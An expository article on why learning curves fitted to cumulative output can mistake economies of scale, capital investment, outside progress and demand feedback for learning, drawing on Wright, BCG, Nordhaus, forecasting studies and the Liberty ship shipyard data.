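# Confounds in estimating learning curves from cumulative output

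## Learning curves and the factors they can absorb

A learning curve relates the cost of making a product, or the labour required, to the number of units made so far. Economists call that number cumulative output and use it as a stand-in for experience. In many industries, cost has fallen by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubled; Mishina, in *Learning by New Experiences*, lists shipbuilding, machine tools, specialty chemicals and semiconductors among them. Manufacturers use the relation to project their costs, and the American military has used it to negotiate contracts. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer point out that people have also often taken the relation as causal and based policy on the assumption that producing more of a product will make it cheaper.

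Attributing falling costs to learning is open to doubt, because a factory changes in other ways while its workers gain experience. Its owners buy machines, move into larger buildings, hire engineers and find new suppliers. Any of these can lower cost, and a graph of cost against cumulative output alone cannot separate their effects from those of learning.

### Wright's aeroplanes

The usual starting point is *Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes* (1936), by T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright. *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses* (Colasuonno, 1967), an Air Force thesis on the early literature, dates the start of Wright's work to 1922. Wright proposed that each time the total number of aeroplanes built doubles, the average labour per plane across that total falls by a constant percentage. The economist Kenneth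 Arrow, who wrote the best-known theory of learning by doing, was struck by how regular the relation seemed. *Arrow’s ‘Learning by Doing’ and Complexity Economics* gives the labour hours for the Nth airframe as proportional to N^(−1/3), or about 20 per cent less labour per doubling.

Wright may not have cared much what the horizontal axis of his learning curve represented. Mishina observes that he wanted to estimate the cost of the Nth aeroplane in a run, and he labelled the axis N. Builders took so long over each plane, and sold so few, that measuring monthly output would have meant counting fractions of a plane. One of Wright's series covered fewer than 150 aircraft and another fewer than 40. He therefore had little choice but to use cumulative output, on which later writers based a good deal of theory.

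Wright gave several reasons for the fall in cost: workmen became more proficient, they were unsettled by fewer changes, the time spent setting up machines and fixtures was spread over more planes, and the plant could employ less skilled labour as it brought in more tooling and standard procedures. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, groups these into three explanations and judges that only one is unambiguously a source of organisational learning. The others fit economies of scale just as well. For example, if preparing the fixtures takes 1,000 hours, that adds 100 hours per plane in a run of ten but only ten hours per plane in a run of a hundred, even if nobody has learned anything. Mishina adds that Wright's list matches, almost point for point, the reasons Adam Smith gave in 1776 for the productivity of a pin factory, and Smith attributed those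 to the size of the operation and its market.

Wright also found that the cost of materials and overhead fell as quantity rose. Workers' growing skill does not easily explain this, because a faster riveter may waste less aluminium but does not lower its price. According to Thompson, Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve.

### The formula and its conversions

In its usual form the curve is a power law:

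cost of unit N = a × N^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. Taking logarithms gives log(cost) = log(a) − b × log(N), which is a straight line with slope −b on logarithmic axes. Doubling N multiplies cost by 2^(−b), whatever the starting N, so the learning rate, the percentage fall in cost per doubling, is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of about 20 per cent, and 0.16 about 10.5 per cent. Mishina's simple fit to the labour hours for Boeing's B-17 bomber has an exponent of 0.472, a learning rate of 27.9 per cent.

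The effect of a small error in the exponent grows over a long forecast. If output rises a thousandfold (about ten doublings), an exponent of 0.32 reduces cost to 11 per cent of its starting level, while an exponent of 0.16 reduces it to 33 per cent. A forecaster who attributes twice the real effect to experience would therefore predict a final cost only a third of the true one.

Two conventions in the older literature can confuse readers. Practitioners often name a curve by the cost that remains after a doubling, so an "80 per cent curve" has a learning rate of 20 per cent, and a "90 per cent curve" is shallower. Wright worked with the average hours over all units so far, while J. R. Crawford, using aircraft data from the Second World War, worked with the hours for each unit. If the average follows a × N^(−b), total hours are a × N^(1−b), and a late unit takes roughly (1 − b) times the average.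 The two lines then run parallel on logarithmic scales, so the exponents are comparable once a run is long, but the curves can differ a good deal in shape over the first few units.

The straight line is itself an approximation. Asher's *Cost-Quantity Relationships in the Airframe Industry* (1956) examined whether it described airframe costs accurately, and Colasuonno reports his main argument against it. Total cost is a sum of parts, and a sum of power laws is a power law only if all the parts have the same exponent, which they don't. The economist Werner Hirsch found that with each doubling of cumulative output, labour fell by about 13 per cent in machining and about 25 per cent in assembly. As output grows, the part whose cost falls more slowly makes up more of the total, and the combined line flattens. So a good straight-line fit is weak evidence that any single process, such as learning,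 produced it.

### From labour hours to all costs

The learning curve covered only direct labour. In the 1960s the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, extended it to every cost of getting a product to its user, including overhead, advertising and research. Bruce Henderson, BCG's founder, explains in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* that the firm chose the name "experience curve" in 1966 to mark the difference. BCG held that costs in constant dollars fell by 20 to 30 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, and that this decline continued without limit. Henderson put the older labour effect at 10 to 15 per cent, less than the 20 per cent that other writers took as normal for aircraft.

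Much of the evidence for the experience curve consisted of prices. BCG developed the concept from semiconductor data, comparing prices from a trade association with the industry's accumulated volume. But prices include profit margins, which change. In a 1974 instalment of *The Experience Curve—Reviewed*, Henderson described products such as gas ranges and polyvinylchloride, whose prices stayed nearly constant for years and then dropped steeply once a fast-growing rival ended the leader's dominance. If a producer's cost falls from 64 to 51 over one doubling of cumulative output while competition forces its price from 100 to 64, cost has fallen by about 20 per cent and price by 36 per cent. A curve fitted to prices in that phase overstates the decline in cost, and one fitted during the flat phase understates it.

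Henderson acknowledged that replacing labour with capital was characteristic of progress down the experience curve, and that costs failed to fall as expected where firms set their requirements for new investment too high. He also admitted that nobody had adequately explained the mechanism. Yet he called the effect so universal that its absence was almost a warning of mismanagement. This makes the claim very hard to refute, because any firm with flat costs can be dismissed as badly managed. Lofthouse (1974), in *Cumulated Output and Cost Behaviour*, doubted BCG's case for pursuing market share. He noted that the argument drew on economies of scale and technological progress as well as learning by doing, but that learning had attracted most of the attention.

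### What else changes as output accumulates

A confound here is a factor that affects cost and is correlated with cumulative output, so an analyst who omits it attributes its effect to experience. Six confounds recur in the literature.

Economies of scale are savings from a higher current rate of output or a larger plant, regardless of past output. For example, a bakery with an oven twice the size may burn less fuel per loaf on its first morning. The effect can be as large as the learning effect being measured. Hirschmann (1964), in *Profit from the Learning Curve*, cites a rule of thumb for process plants that doubling capacity multiplies construction cost by 2^0.7, or about 1.6, so construction cost per unit of capacity falls by 19 per cent. If plant size doubled with each doubling of an industry's cumulative output, this rule alone would very nearly produce the classic 80 per cent curve.

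Cost analysts sometimes add the production rate to the equation. Ahern and Ritschel (2025) trace the practice in American defence reports to 1974 and give the form Y = A × X^b × R^c, where Y is the cost of unit X and R is the number of units per period or lot (b is negative in their notation). In principle, the rate effect differs from learning because it affects the cost of the current lot but does not carry over to the next. But Mishina warns that cumulative output is the rate of output summed over time, and that when both rise together, a regression cannot reliably separate their effects (a problem called collinearity).

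Capital deepening, which means more or better equipment per worker, especially affects curves fitted to labour hours. A workshop might buy a riveting machine and see its hours per wing drop the following week. Colasuonno retells a case from G. W. Carr, an early critic of the straight line, in which two competing aircraft makers had almost identical overall costs, but one spent heavily on tools while the other had a small tool budget and used many hours of labour. A firm that moved from the second approach to the first would show a clear learning curve in hours but none in dollars.

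Input prices need no change in the factory at all. When copper gets cheaper, so does cable. They can also push the other way, and Hirschmann has a good example in a type of oil-refining plant, the fluid catalytic cracker. By 1955, he reports, the industry could duplicate the capacity of the original 1942 plant at a third of the cost in constant dollars, which works out at 20 per cent less per doubling of installed capacity. Construction prices had meanwhile risen 2.2 times, so in the dollars people actually paid the decline was only about 6 per cent per doubling. (He drew the line through two points, and any two points make a straight line.)

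Research can lower costs even for people who have never made the product. If a laboratory finds a better catalyst, a newcomer who buys it benefits too, as does the oldest producer. Changes in product quality alter what counts as a "unit". A car maker that drops a coat of paint will record fewer hours per car, even though its painters have not improved. If an aircraft maker adds equipment to each plane, the extra work may hide real learning.

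Selection can look like learning in average cost data. If the three highest-cost mills out of ten shut down, average cost falls even if no surviving mill has improved. BCG suggested that the experience curve may work because competition "weeds out" firms with a poor combination of costs.

Cause can also run backwards, since a falling price brings in buyers and so raises cumulative output.

### A plant that never learns

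The error from omitting a factor is easiest to see when the true causes are known, so the figures below describe an invented plant. Each doubling of machines per worker cuts the labour needed per unit by a fifth. Nothing else affects it, so workers do not get faster with experience.

| Cumulative output | Machines per 100 workers | Labour hours per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 20 | 800 |
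| 400 | 40 | 640 |
| 800 | 80 | 512 |
| 1,600 | 160 | 410 |

An analyst who has only the first and last columns will find a perfect straight line on logarithmic scales, with an exponent of 0.32 and a learning rate of 20 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but the interpretation is wrong because of omitted-variable bias. The analyst has left out a variable that affects the result and is correlated with one in the equation, so the coefficient on the included variable also reflects the effect of the missing one.

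A short formula gives the size of the error. Let β be the true exponent on experience and γ the exponent on machines per worker, and suppose that machines per worker grow as the power δ of cumulative output. Leaving machines out produces a fitted exponent of

b = β + γ × δ

In the invented plant, β is 0, γ is 0.32 and δ is 1, which gives the spurious exponent of 0.32. If machines per worker had grown only as the square root of cumulative output, the analyst would have estimated an exponent of 0.16, or a learning rate of 10.5 per cent. The bias is negative when the missing factor raises cost. In Hirschmann's refinery example, rising construction prices reduce the estimated exponent from 0.32 to about 0.09.

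Adding the machine column to the regression would not help this analyst, because machines and cumulative output rise exactly together and no statistical method can separate their effects. It would help if one changed without the other. Suppose the owners stop buying machines and the plant goes on to a cumulative output of 3,200. The fitted curve predicts 328 hours per unit, but the plant still takes 410. Real data seldom separate the two so clearly, and figures for capital often do not exist, which led to a long argument over the American Liberty ships of the Second World War.

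### When the machine is part of the learning

Controlling for every other factor and counting only what remains as experience can be just as wrong. In a second plant with exactly the same figures, the managers had no idea at the start which machines they needed. While building the first hundred units, they saw that the work always jammed at the same joint, so they ordered a machine for that joint. The next hundred units exposed another jam, and so on. Without the experience, they would have bought nothing or bought the wrong thing.

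In this plant, experience lowers cost through the machine, so the whole fall from 1,000 hours to 410 is an effect of experience, and 0.32 is the correct exponent. An analyst who had enough variation in the data to control for machines would get an exponent of zero and report that no learning had occurred. But that exponent would measure only how much labour falls with experience when the equipment stays the same.

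Real plants mix the two cases. Hirschmann describes how the operators of catalytic crackers learned which parts of a unit had safety margins to spare and which held back the rest, so that the refinery could then remove the bottleneck. By 1951 such units worldwide were processing about a third more than their design capacity. The operators' knowledge came from running the units, but acting on it took capital and engineering, and Hirschmann says that each further bottleneck took more of both. He therefore counted technological progress as "a kind of learning" and included tool designers and process engineers among the learners. That is reasonable where the engineers used knowledge gained from running the plant. It is much less reasonable for a device that an outside supplier would have invented anyway, and his figures do not separate the two kinds of improvement.

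If half the growth in machines (on the logarithmic scale) came from what the managers had learned and half from cheap credit, the true exponent in the invented plant would be 0.16. Leaving machines out of the regression gives 0.32 and controlling for them gives zero, so neither estimate is correct. To separate the two causes, an analyst needs to know whether the owners would have bought each machine without the earlier production. If a new plant with the same machines reaches 410 hours on its first day, that shows the improvement comes from the equipment, but the equipment may exist only because someone at the old plant learned what to order.

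## Why experience, time and demand are hard to separate

The owners of the invented plant could stop buying machines and see whether labour hours kept falling, but they could not stop time from passing. Inventions and know-how reach an industry from outside every year, and in most industries cumulative output rises every year too. Lower costs can also raise output, because buyers respond to price. Nordhaus (2009) combined these effects in one small model in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. He was concerned with energy and climate models, which had begun to use learning curves to predict the cost of technologies such as solar and wind power.

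### A model of cost and demand

In the model, b is the true effect of experience, which may differ from the exponent an analyst would fit. Cost depends on experience and on the date:

cost = constant × e^(−h × time) × (cumulative output)^(−b)

The rate h covers every source of falling cost other than the producers' own learning. Nordhaus lists knowledge from other industries, research, economies of scale and fundamental inventions. If cumulative output grows at a rate g, then

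rate of cost decline = h + b × g

Price moves in proportion to cost, and buyers respond to price. The elasticity ε measures how strongly: a price cut of 1 per cent raises sales by ε per cent. Demand also grows by itself at a rate z, as population and incomes rise. So

rate of output growth = ε × (rate of cost decline) + z

The model assumes that output has always grown at the same steady rate, in which case cumulative output grows at that rate too. (With growth of 5 per cent a year, the total so far is always 20 times the current annual output.) The same g therefore appears in both equations, and solving them together gives

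rate of cost decline = (h + bz) / (1 − εb)

rate of output growth = (εh + z) / (1 − εb)

On logarithmic axes, the slope of cost against cumulative output is the first rate divided by the second:

fitted exponent = (h + bz) / (εh + z)

This equals b only if h is zero. Otherwise, recovering b requires reliable figures for outside progress, the elasticity of demand and the growth of demand by itself, and a graph of cost against cumulative output provides none of them.

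Nordhaus works an example in which the elasticity is 1, demand grows by itself at 4 per cent a year, and outside progress lowers cost by 1 per cent a year. The first two rows of the table are his, and the other two use the same formula with different values of h.

| True exponent b | Outside progress h | Cost decline per year | Output growth per year | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 0.20 |
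| 0.25 | 1% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1.3% | 5.3% | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | −1% | 0 | 4.0% | 0 |

In the first row nobody learns, yet the fitted exponent of 0.2 corresponds to a learning rate of 13 per cent. In the second row experience lowers cost by 16 per cent per doubling, but the analyst reports 24 per cent. The last row might describe an industry whose materials get more expensive each year. Its producers learn as fast as those in the second row, but cost stays flat, so the analyst finds no learning.

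The size of the error is

fitted exponent − b = h × (1 − εb) / (εh + z)

which simplifies to h/g. This is the omitted-variable formula from the invented plant, with the calendar in place of the machines. When h is positive, the bias is upward if εb is less than 1. The text of the 2009 working paper prints this condition the wrong way round, as εb greater than 1, and so does the summary that Nordhaus (2011) published under the same title. The surrounding sentence shows that it is a slip, because it says that the bias is upward for elasticities below about 4, and with b at 0.25 an elasticity below 4 makes εb less than 1. The abstract of the journal version, which Nordhaus (2014) published in *The Energy Journal*, keeps the conclusion that the estimates will generally be too high.

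In the model, an industry can grow steadily only if εb is less than 1. If εb were 1 or more, each fall in cost would attract enough buyers, and so add enough experience, to make the next fall at least as large. The model therefore predicts that the estimated exponent will be too high in any steadily growing industry with some outside progress.

### When lower cost raises output

Reverse causality is easiest to see in an example without learning. *How useful are learning curves, really?*, from the innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives one based loosely on solar panels. In 1976 an industry has a cumulative output of 0.4 megawatts, half of it made in the last two years. Its costs then fall by 20 per cent every two years regardless of how much it produces, and each 20 per cent price cut doubles demand. The industry makes another 0.4 megawatts by 1978, bringing the total to 0.8,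 and the total reaches 1.6 by 1980. Cost has fallen by exactly 20 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, so an analyst would see a perfect 80 per cent learning curve even though production has no effect on cost.

This is Nordhaus's formula with b and z both set to zero, which leaves a fitted exponent of 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand. If demand doubles when price falls by a fifth, ε is about 3.1 and the fitted exponent is 0.32. An 80 per cent learning curve has the same exponent, so the analyst mistakes buyers' response to price for learning.

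Buyers' response to price does not cause all of the bias in the model. In the first row of the table, the fitted exponent would be 0.25 if buyers ignored price completely, which is higher than the 0.2 with an elasticity of 1. Responsive buyers make output grow faster, which spreads the same outside progress over more doublings. Falling cost and rising output are enough to produce a false learning curve, even if the two trends are unrelated. Responsive buyers make the trends occur together where they otherwise might not, and they also link cost to output in the fluctuations around the trends.

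An analyst might hope to remove the trends and study the fluctuations that remain. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes a simulation from Thompson's 2012 paper. Cost in the simulated industry depended only on time and on random disturbances that carried over from one period to the next, and demand was elastic. Although experience had no effect on cost, regressions of cost on experience still found an effect.

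Suppose copper becomes cheap and stays cheap for five years, so a cable maker's costs are below trend throughout. The low price brings in extra orders, and by the fifth year the firm's cumulative output is above trend. Low cost and high experience then appear together, which looks like learning in the regression. A single month of cheap copper would distort the estimate less, because it would be brief and would barely change cumulative output. The simulation shows that a false result can arise under ordinary conditions, but not how much of any real industry's curve is false. Thompson argued only that direct evidence had not adequately supported the step from a cost pattern to a theory of organisational learning.

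One remedy is to find something that affects cost only by changing output. Economists call this an instrumental variable, and Söderholm and Sundqvist proposed the method for energy technologies in 2007. A foreign subsidy for buying wind turbines might work as an instrument for a domestic turbine maker, provided that it did not also fund research or raise the price of steel. Wartime demand is similar, because armies order bombers out of need and will buy them at almost any price.

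### Why a time trend often fails

Including the date in the regression alongside cumulative output, the obvious response to Nordhaus, can separate their effects only if the two move differently, which they seldom do.

If output grows at a constant rate, the logarithm of cumulative output is a straight line in time. Cost then falls at the rate h + b × g, and any combination of h and b with the same total fits equally well, however many years of data are collected at that growth rate. If cumulative output grows at 5 per cent a year and cost falls at 1 per cent, the cause might be time alone (h = 1 per cent, b = 0) or experience alone (h = 0, b = 0.2). It could also be a strong experience effect (b = 2) that offsets a 9 per cent annual rise in cost from other causes (h = −9 per cent).

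Output fluctuates, but summing it smooths out most of the fluctuations. A factory that has already made 1,000 units and makes 100 in a normal year might make 120 in a good year and 80 in a bad one. Its annual output then varies by 20 per cent either way, but its cumulative total ends the year at 1,120 or 1,080, within 2 per cent of the usual 1,100. For output that follows a random walk around a growth rate r, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give an approximate formula in which the variance of growth in cumulative output is the variance of growth in output multiplied by tanh(r/2), which is close to r/2 when r is small. At 10 per cent growth a year, the variance of growth in cumulative output is only about a twentieth of the variance of growth in output. Even in American air force contracts from 1942 to 1944, monthly output growth had a standard deviation of 4.7 percentage points, compared with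 about 0.6 for growth in cumulative output.

Collinearity of this kind does not by itself bias the estimate of b, but it makes the estimate so imprecise that a small change in the data or the equation can move it a long way. Nordhaus found this when he used American statistics.

Nordhaus's first test used productivity in the whole non-farm business sector from 1948 to 2007. He estimated cumulative output from 1800 onwards, using government figures from 1929 and assuming growth of 3.9 per cent a year before that. With time alone in the equation, productivity rose by 1.05 per cent a year. With cumulative output alone, the exponent was 0.278, which is plausible. With both, the exponent jumped to 2.149, which would mean that each doubling of cumulative output more than quadrupled productivity. Other influences would then have had to reduce productivity by roughly 7 per cent a year to produce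 the growth actually recorded. He gave the 2.149 a margin of only 0.27, which is probably far too narrow. In the 2011 summary he adds that, with experience alone in the equation, the errors had a correlation of 0.89 from one year to the next, so 60 years of data contain much less independent information than 60 separate observations would.

The second test covered 34 industry groups, among them farms, rail transport, computers and motion pictures, with data starting in 1947 or 1959. Nordhaus measured falling cost by the rise in average hourly earnings relative to the price of the product. If wages double while the price stays the same, producers must be getting more from each hour of work or saving elsewhere. Without a time trend, only four of the 34 exponents lay between 0 and 0.5, the range he considered plausible (0.5 is a learning rate of 29 per cent). The median was 1.16, the mean 2.10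 and the highest 10.1. When he estimated each industry again with a time trend, the correlation between the two sets of exponents was 0.009, so an industry's exponent from one equation was practically useless for predicting its exponent from the other.

Slow growth may explain many of the very high estimates. In the model, the fitted exponent is too high by h/g, where h is the annual rate at which outside progress cuts cost and g is the annual growth rate of cumulative output. If both rates are 1 per cent, as can easily happen in a mature industry, the exponent is too high by 1.

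A defender of learning curves could object that Wright studied the production of particular aeroplanes, so nobody should expect a single curve for all of American farming. Nordhaus replies that the national figures for output and prices are unusually good. He also shows in an appendix that an average of many learning curves is itself a learning curve if output in each industry grows steadily, industries that learn faster do not also grow faster, and statisticians measure productivity correctly. The second condition is doubtful, since in his own model faster learning leads to faster growth. The test is therefore strong evidence against estimating learning exponents from broad industry data, but much weaker evidence about learning in a single factory.

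The same problem can occur in narrower data. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite Papineau (2006), a study of renewable energy in several countries in which adding a time trend greatly reduced the estimated effect of experience. Söderholm and Sundqvist found similar drops, though not in every version of their equations. When they included research spending, the time trend tended to capture the effect of research, while the experience exponent stayed fairly stable.

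### The forecasters' reply

Someone who only wants to know what a product will cost in ten years may not care why the cost is falling. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested how well learning curves predict costs. They collected cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy equipment, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. In a procedure called hindcasting, they treated each year in turn as the present, fitted several formulas to the earlier data, and compared the predictions with actual later costs.

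The learning curve is also called Wright's law. Its main rival was a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year regardless of output. A third formula, from Goddard, used only annual output, to represent economies of scale. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between formulas.

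Nagy and colleagues explain the near tie with an argument Sahal made in 1979. If cost falls at a steady rate and cumulative output grows at a steady rate, cost will follow a learning curve whose exponent is the first rate divided by the second. They calculated this ratio for each technology, and it closely matched the exponent fitted directly. Cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. So the forecasting comparison, which might have settled whether experience or time drives costs down, mostly used data for which both explanations lead to the same forecasts.

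They also tried a formula with both time and cumulative output, the combination that Nordhaus had estimated. It fitted past data well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that they dropped it from the comparison. Collinearity would be expected to cause such errors. The regression can produce a pair of absurd estimates, such as a huge learning effect offset by a decline over time, that still predict well until one of the trends changes.

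Nagy and colleagues found that Goddard's formula, which predicts cost from annual output, did worse than the others over short horizons, and they took this to suggest a learning effect on top of economies of scale. But Moore's law, which uses no production figures, also beat it. Goddard's formula may have done worse simply because annual output is less smooth than time or cumulative output. Nagy and colleagues also acknowledge that annual output rarely fell much in their data. Such falls would help separate scale from experience, because scale shrinks while experience keeps growing.

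Four years later, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts ought to be. They used 51 technologies and related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative output. If the learning curve is true, the expected squared error in log cost is proportional to

τ + (τ²/m) × G² / (v + g²)

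Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to fit the curve. The average growth rate of cumulative output was g in the past and will be G in the forecast period, and v is the variance of past growth. The first τ comes from future random shocks. The rest comes from error in the estimated exponent, which is smaller when past growth was uneven. If cumulative output has grown at a constant rate and continues to do so, the fraction on the right equals 1 and the expression is the same as for Moore's law. Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law is just as good, and more convenient, for business-as-usual forecasts.

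The comparison favors the learning curve in one respect, because Lafond and colleagues used the true later values of cumulative output, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. If buyers respond to price, those values already carry information about the cost being forecast. Other studies give mixed evidence. Alberth found in 2008 that learning curves forecast far better than time trends, while Magee and co-authors reported in 2016 that costs kept falling exponentially even in fields where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

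### Predicting the effect of extra production

A government that wants to know whether subsidising production will make a product cheap needs much more from a learning curve than a forecaster who assumes that trends will continue, because the government plans to break the trend. The next table gives three explanations that perfectly fit the earlier case, in which cumulative output grows by 5 per cent a year and cost falls by 1 per cent.

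| Explanation | Cost decline per year if growth stays at 5% | Cost decline per year if growth slows to 2% | Cost decline from one extra doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only (b = 0) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0 |
| Half and half (b = 0.1) | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.7% |
| Experience only (b = 0.2) | 1.0% | 0.4% | 12.9% |

All three are equally good forecasts while growth stays at 5 per cent, so hindcasting on such data could not rank them. A government that pays for an extra doubling of cumulative output could get a 13 per cent cost reduction or none. Forecasters also have a problem if the market saturates and growth slows.

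The formula from Lafond and colleagues shows that a break in the growth trend makes forecasts less accurate even when experience really is the cause of falling costs. Suppose an analyst fits the curve to five yearly changes with steady growth in cumulative output and forecasts ten years ahead. If a subsidy then doubles the growth rate, the formula gives 90 instead of 30. The typical error scales with the square root of that value, so it is about 1.7 times as large. This calculation assumes the learning curve is real, and Lafond and colleagues say they did not test whether their results could also arise from a spurious one.

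Climate modellers have defended learning curves on the grounds that a forecast does not need to explain anything, so research, scale and experience can be combined in one factor that matches the data. *Bending the learning curve* (Witajewski-Baltvilks, Verdolini and Tavoni, 2015) partly supports this defence. It shows that leaving out some causes of falling cost can be acceptable in a model under some conditions, but that reverse causality is a serious problem. Such models normally include a separate equation for how cheaper turbines lead to more turbines being built. If the estimated learning curve already includes that effect, the model in effect counts it twice.

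With a method designed to withstand reverse causality, Witajewski-Baltvilks and colleagues estimated a higher learning rate than the usual regression for solar panels and almost the same rate for wind turbines. This is a good reason not to assume that every correction lowers the learning rate. It does not refute Nordhaus, because they were estimating a slope that would make climate models predict well, which need not be the effect of experience alone.

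Overestimating the learning exponent can lead a model to select the more expensive technology. If producing a solar panel today makes all later panels cheaper, the model should subtract those future savings from the panel's cost. Nordhaus calculated that, with an exponent of 0.2 and a discount rate of 5 per cent, the cost of an extra unit after this subtraction is 49 per cent of its current production cost if output grows at 3 per cent a year, and 61 per cent if it grows at 10 per cent. If the technology would have improved anyway, the extra unit produces no such savings, and the model understates its cost by 39 to 51 per cent. This biases the model towards that technology over a rival with a lower estimated exponent, whichever is cheaper.

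Dividing progress into b and h also has the problem seen in the second invented plant, where experience lowered cost through the machines. Nordhaus includes research and economies of scale in h, as if they depended only on time. But firms often pay for research out of sales and build larger plants because they expect to sell more, so a subsidy that raises output could lower cost through h even if b is zero.

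## Liberty ships: missing data on capital and quality

In 1941 the United States Maritime Commission, the agency in charge of merchant shipbuilding, began expanding the country's cargo fleet. Over four years, 16 shipyards delivered 2,699 Liberty ships, of which 2,580 followed one standard design. Output per worker rose by about 40 per cent a year for three years, and economists came to regard this as some of the best evidence for learning by doing. They had good data on ships and labour but almost none on the equipment in the yards, and they assumed that quality did not change from ship to ship.

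### Why the programme looked like a clean experiment

A Liberty ship was a welded cargo vessel with a displacement of about 7,000 tons. In most yards, steel came in on the landward side, welders joined it into large sections in a prefabrication area, and cranes lifted the sections onto the hull. The hull stood on a berth, called a way, until the yard launched it and moved it to a dock for finishing. Workers usually laid the next keel on the empty way within a day.

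The Liberty ship data seemed free of several problems that trouble other learning studies. The yards made the same product repeatedly, so a "unit" appeared to mean the same thing throughout. They opened on different dates, so at any given time some had much more experience than others, and a regression might separate the effect of experience from that of calendar time. The government was buying ships to fight a war, so it was unlikely to have ordered more because costs fell. Writing in 1993 about rapid national growth, the economist Robert Lucas called the Liberty data "the best evidence I know of that bears on on-the-job productivity change" and considered the experiment exceptionally clean.

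Searle's *Productivity changes in selected wartime shipbuilding programs* (1946), which the *Monthly Labor Review* had printed in December 1945, first drew economists' attention to the programme. Searle found that labour hours per ship in individual yards fell by 12 to 24 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output. Thompson's working paper *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (1997) uses the Commission's archives and gives the hours for the four largest yards.

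| Yard | Liberty ships built | First ship (thousand hours) | Record ship (thousand hours) | Last ship (thousand hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calship, Los Angeles | 336 | 1,735 | 406 | 475 |
| Richmond No. 2 | 351 | 1,164 | 302 | 352 |
| Bethlehem-Fairfield | 284 | 1,199 | 412 | 465 |
| Oregon | 330 | 1,058 | 294 | 530 |

The California Shipbuilding Corporation (Calship) cut labour per ship by nearly three quarters between its first and last Liberty ships. A line through those two points has an exponent of 0.22, or a learning rate of 14 per cent. But in all four yards the last ship took more labour than the record ship, and at Oregon it took 80 per cent more. A simple learning curve predicts that hours fall as cumulative output rises, so something else must have affected hours, at least towards the end.

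### Counting berths instead of cranes

Leonard Rapping's study of 1965 did most to establish learning as the explanation. He used a production function, an equation that relates output to the inputs that go into it:

monthly output = A × e^(λ × time) × ways^α × labour^β × (cumulative output)^γ

Output is the tonnage a yard delivered in a month, and labour is the hours its employees worked. The exponent γ measures how much more a yard delivers when it has produced more in the past, holding labour and the number of ways fixed. The term with λ is a time trend.

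Rapping pooled data from 15 yards and ran six versions of the regression, which put γ between 0.11 and 0.34, with an average of 0.23. At the average, a doubling of cumulative output raises monthly output by 17 per cent, with a range of 8 to 27 per cent across the six versions. (The 1997 working paper gives the range as 11 to 34 per cent, but those figures are the exponents written as percentages.) Adding the time trend made little difference to the result, which seemed to answer the objection that experience was only a proxy for the date.

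Twenty-five years later, in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) studied the wartime yards again to find out how long such learning lasts. They added data on labour turnover, and Rapping's main findings held up. But they also used his measure of capital, the number of shipways.

The number of ways hardly changed within any one yard. If a yard doubled the lifting power of its cranes and built a second prefabrication hall, it still had the same number of ways, so the regression included no new capital. It then had to attribute the extra ships to some other term, and cumulative output was rising all the time. This is the same omitted-variable error as in the example of the invented plant, except that the regression used a nearly constant number in place of machines per worker.

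Yards also equipped their ways very differently. Thompson compared four yards of above-average productivity with three below average, when each was building the twelfth ship on its ways. The more productive yards had 41 tons of crane capacity per way, compared with 27 at the others, and 44,500 square feet of prefabrication space, compared with 27,700. Crane capacity limited the size of the sections a yard could assemble away from the hull, where welders could position the plates conveniently and use automatic machines. Prefabrication also greatly shortened ships' time on the ways. However, better-equipped yards were not always more productive. Bethlehem-Fairfield had spent the most on machinery per way of the seven yards and was still in the less productive group.

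A comparison between yards cannot show that equipment explains improvement over time, because every yard might have had all its equipment from the start. Calship, however, got some of its equipment later. In early 1941 the Commission approved $9.1 million for the yard's first fourteen ways and their supporting facilities, about a third of what it eventually authorised there. Across the whole programme, it spent another $31 million on existing yards between July 1943 and June 1944, none of it on new ways.

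Rapping had urged "extreme caution" in interpreting his regressions. Most of those who cited him left the warning out.

### Putting capital into the equation

In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, published in the *Journal of Political Economy*, Thompson (2001) used archival records of capital authorisations for six yards. An authorisation is permission to spend a given sum on cranes, buildings or other facilities. Thompson used these sums to estimate each yard's capital at each date, so his production function could include a measure of capital that changed as the yards grew.

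Adding the new capital figures lowered the experience exponent from 0.493 to 0.291. A doubling of cumulative output therefore raised monthly output by 22 per cent, rather than the 41 per cent estimated without capital. If the same workforce turns out 22 per cent more ships, each ship takes 18 per cent less labour; the larger exponent implies 29 per cent less. Over five doublings, say from the 10th ship to the 320th, the uncorrected exponent implies 5.5 times as much output from the same inputs, and the corrected one 2.7 times.

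The two exponents differ by 0.202, which is the bias from leaving capital out and about two fifths of the original estimate. Thompson estimates that capital accounts for up to half of the measured growth in productivity.

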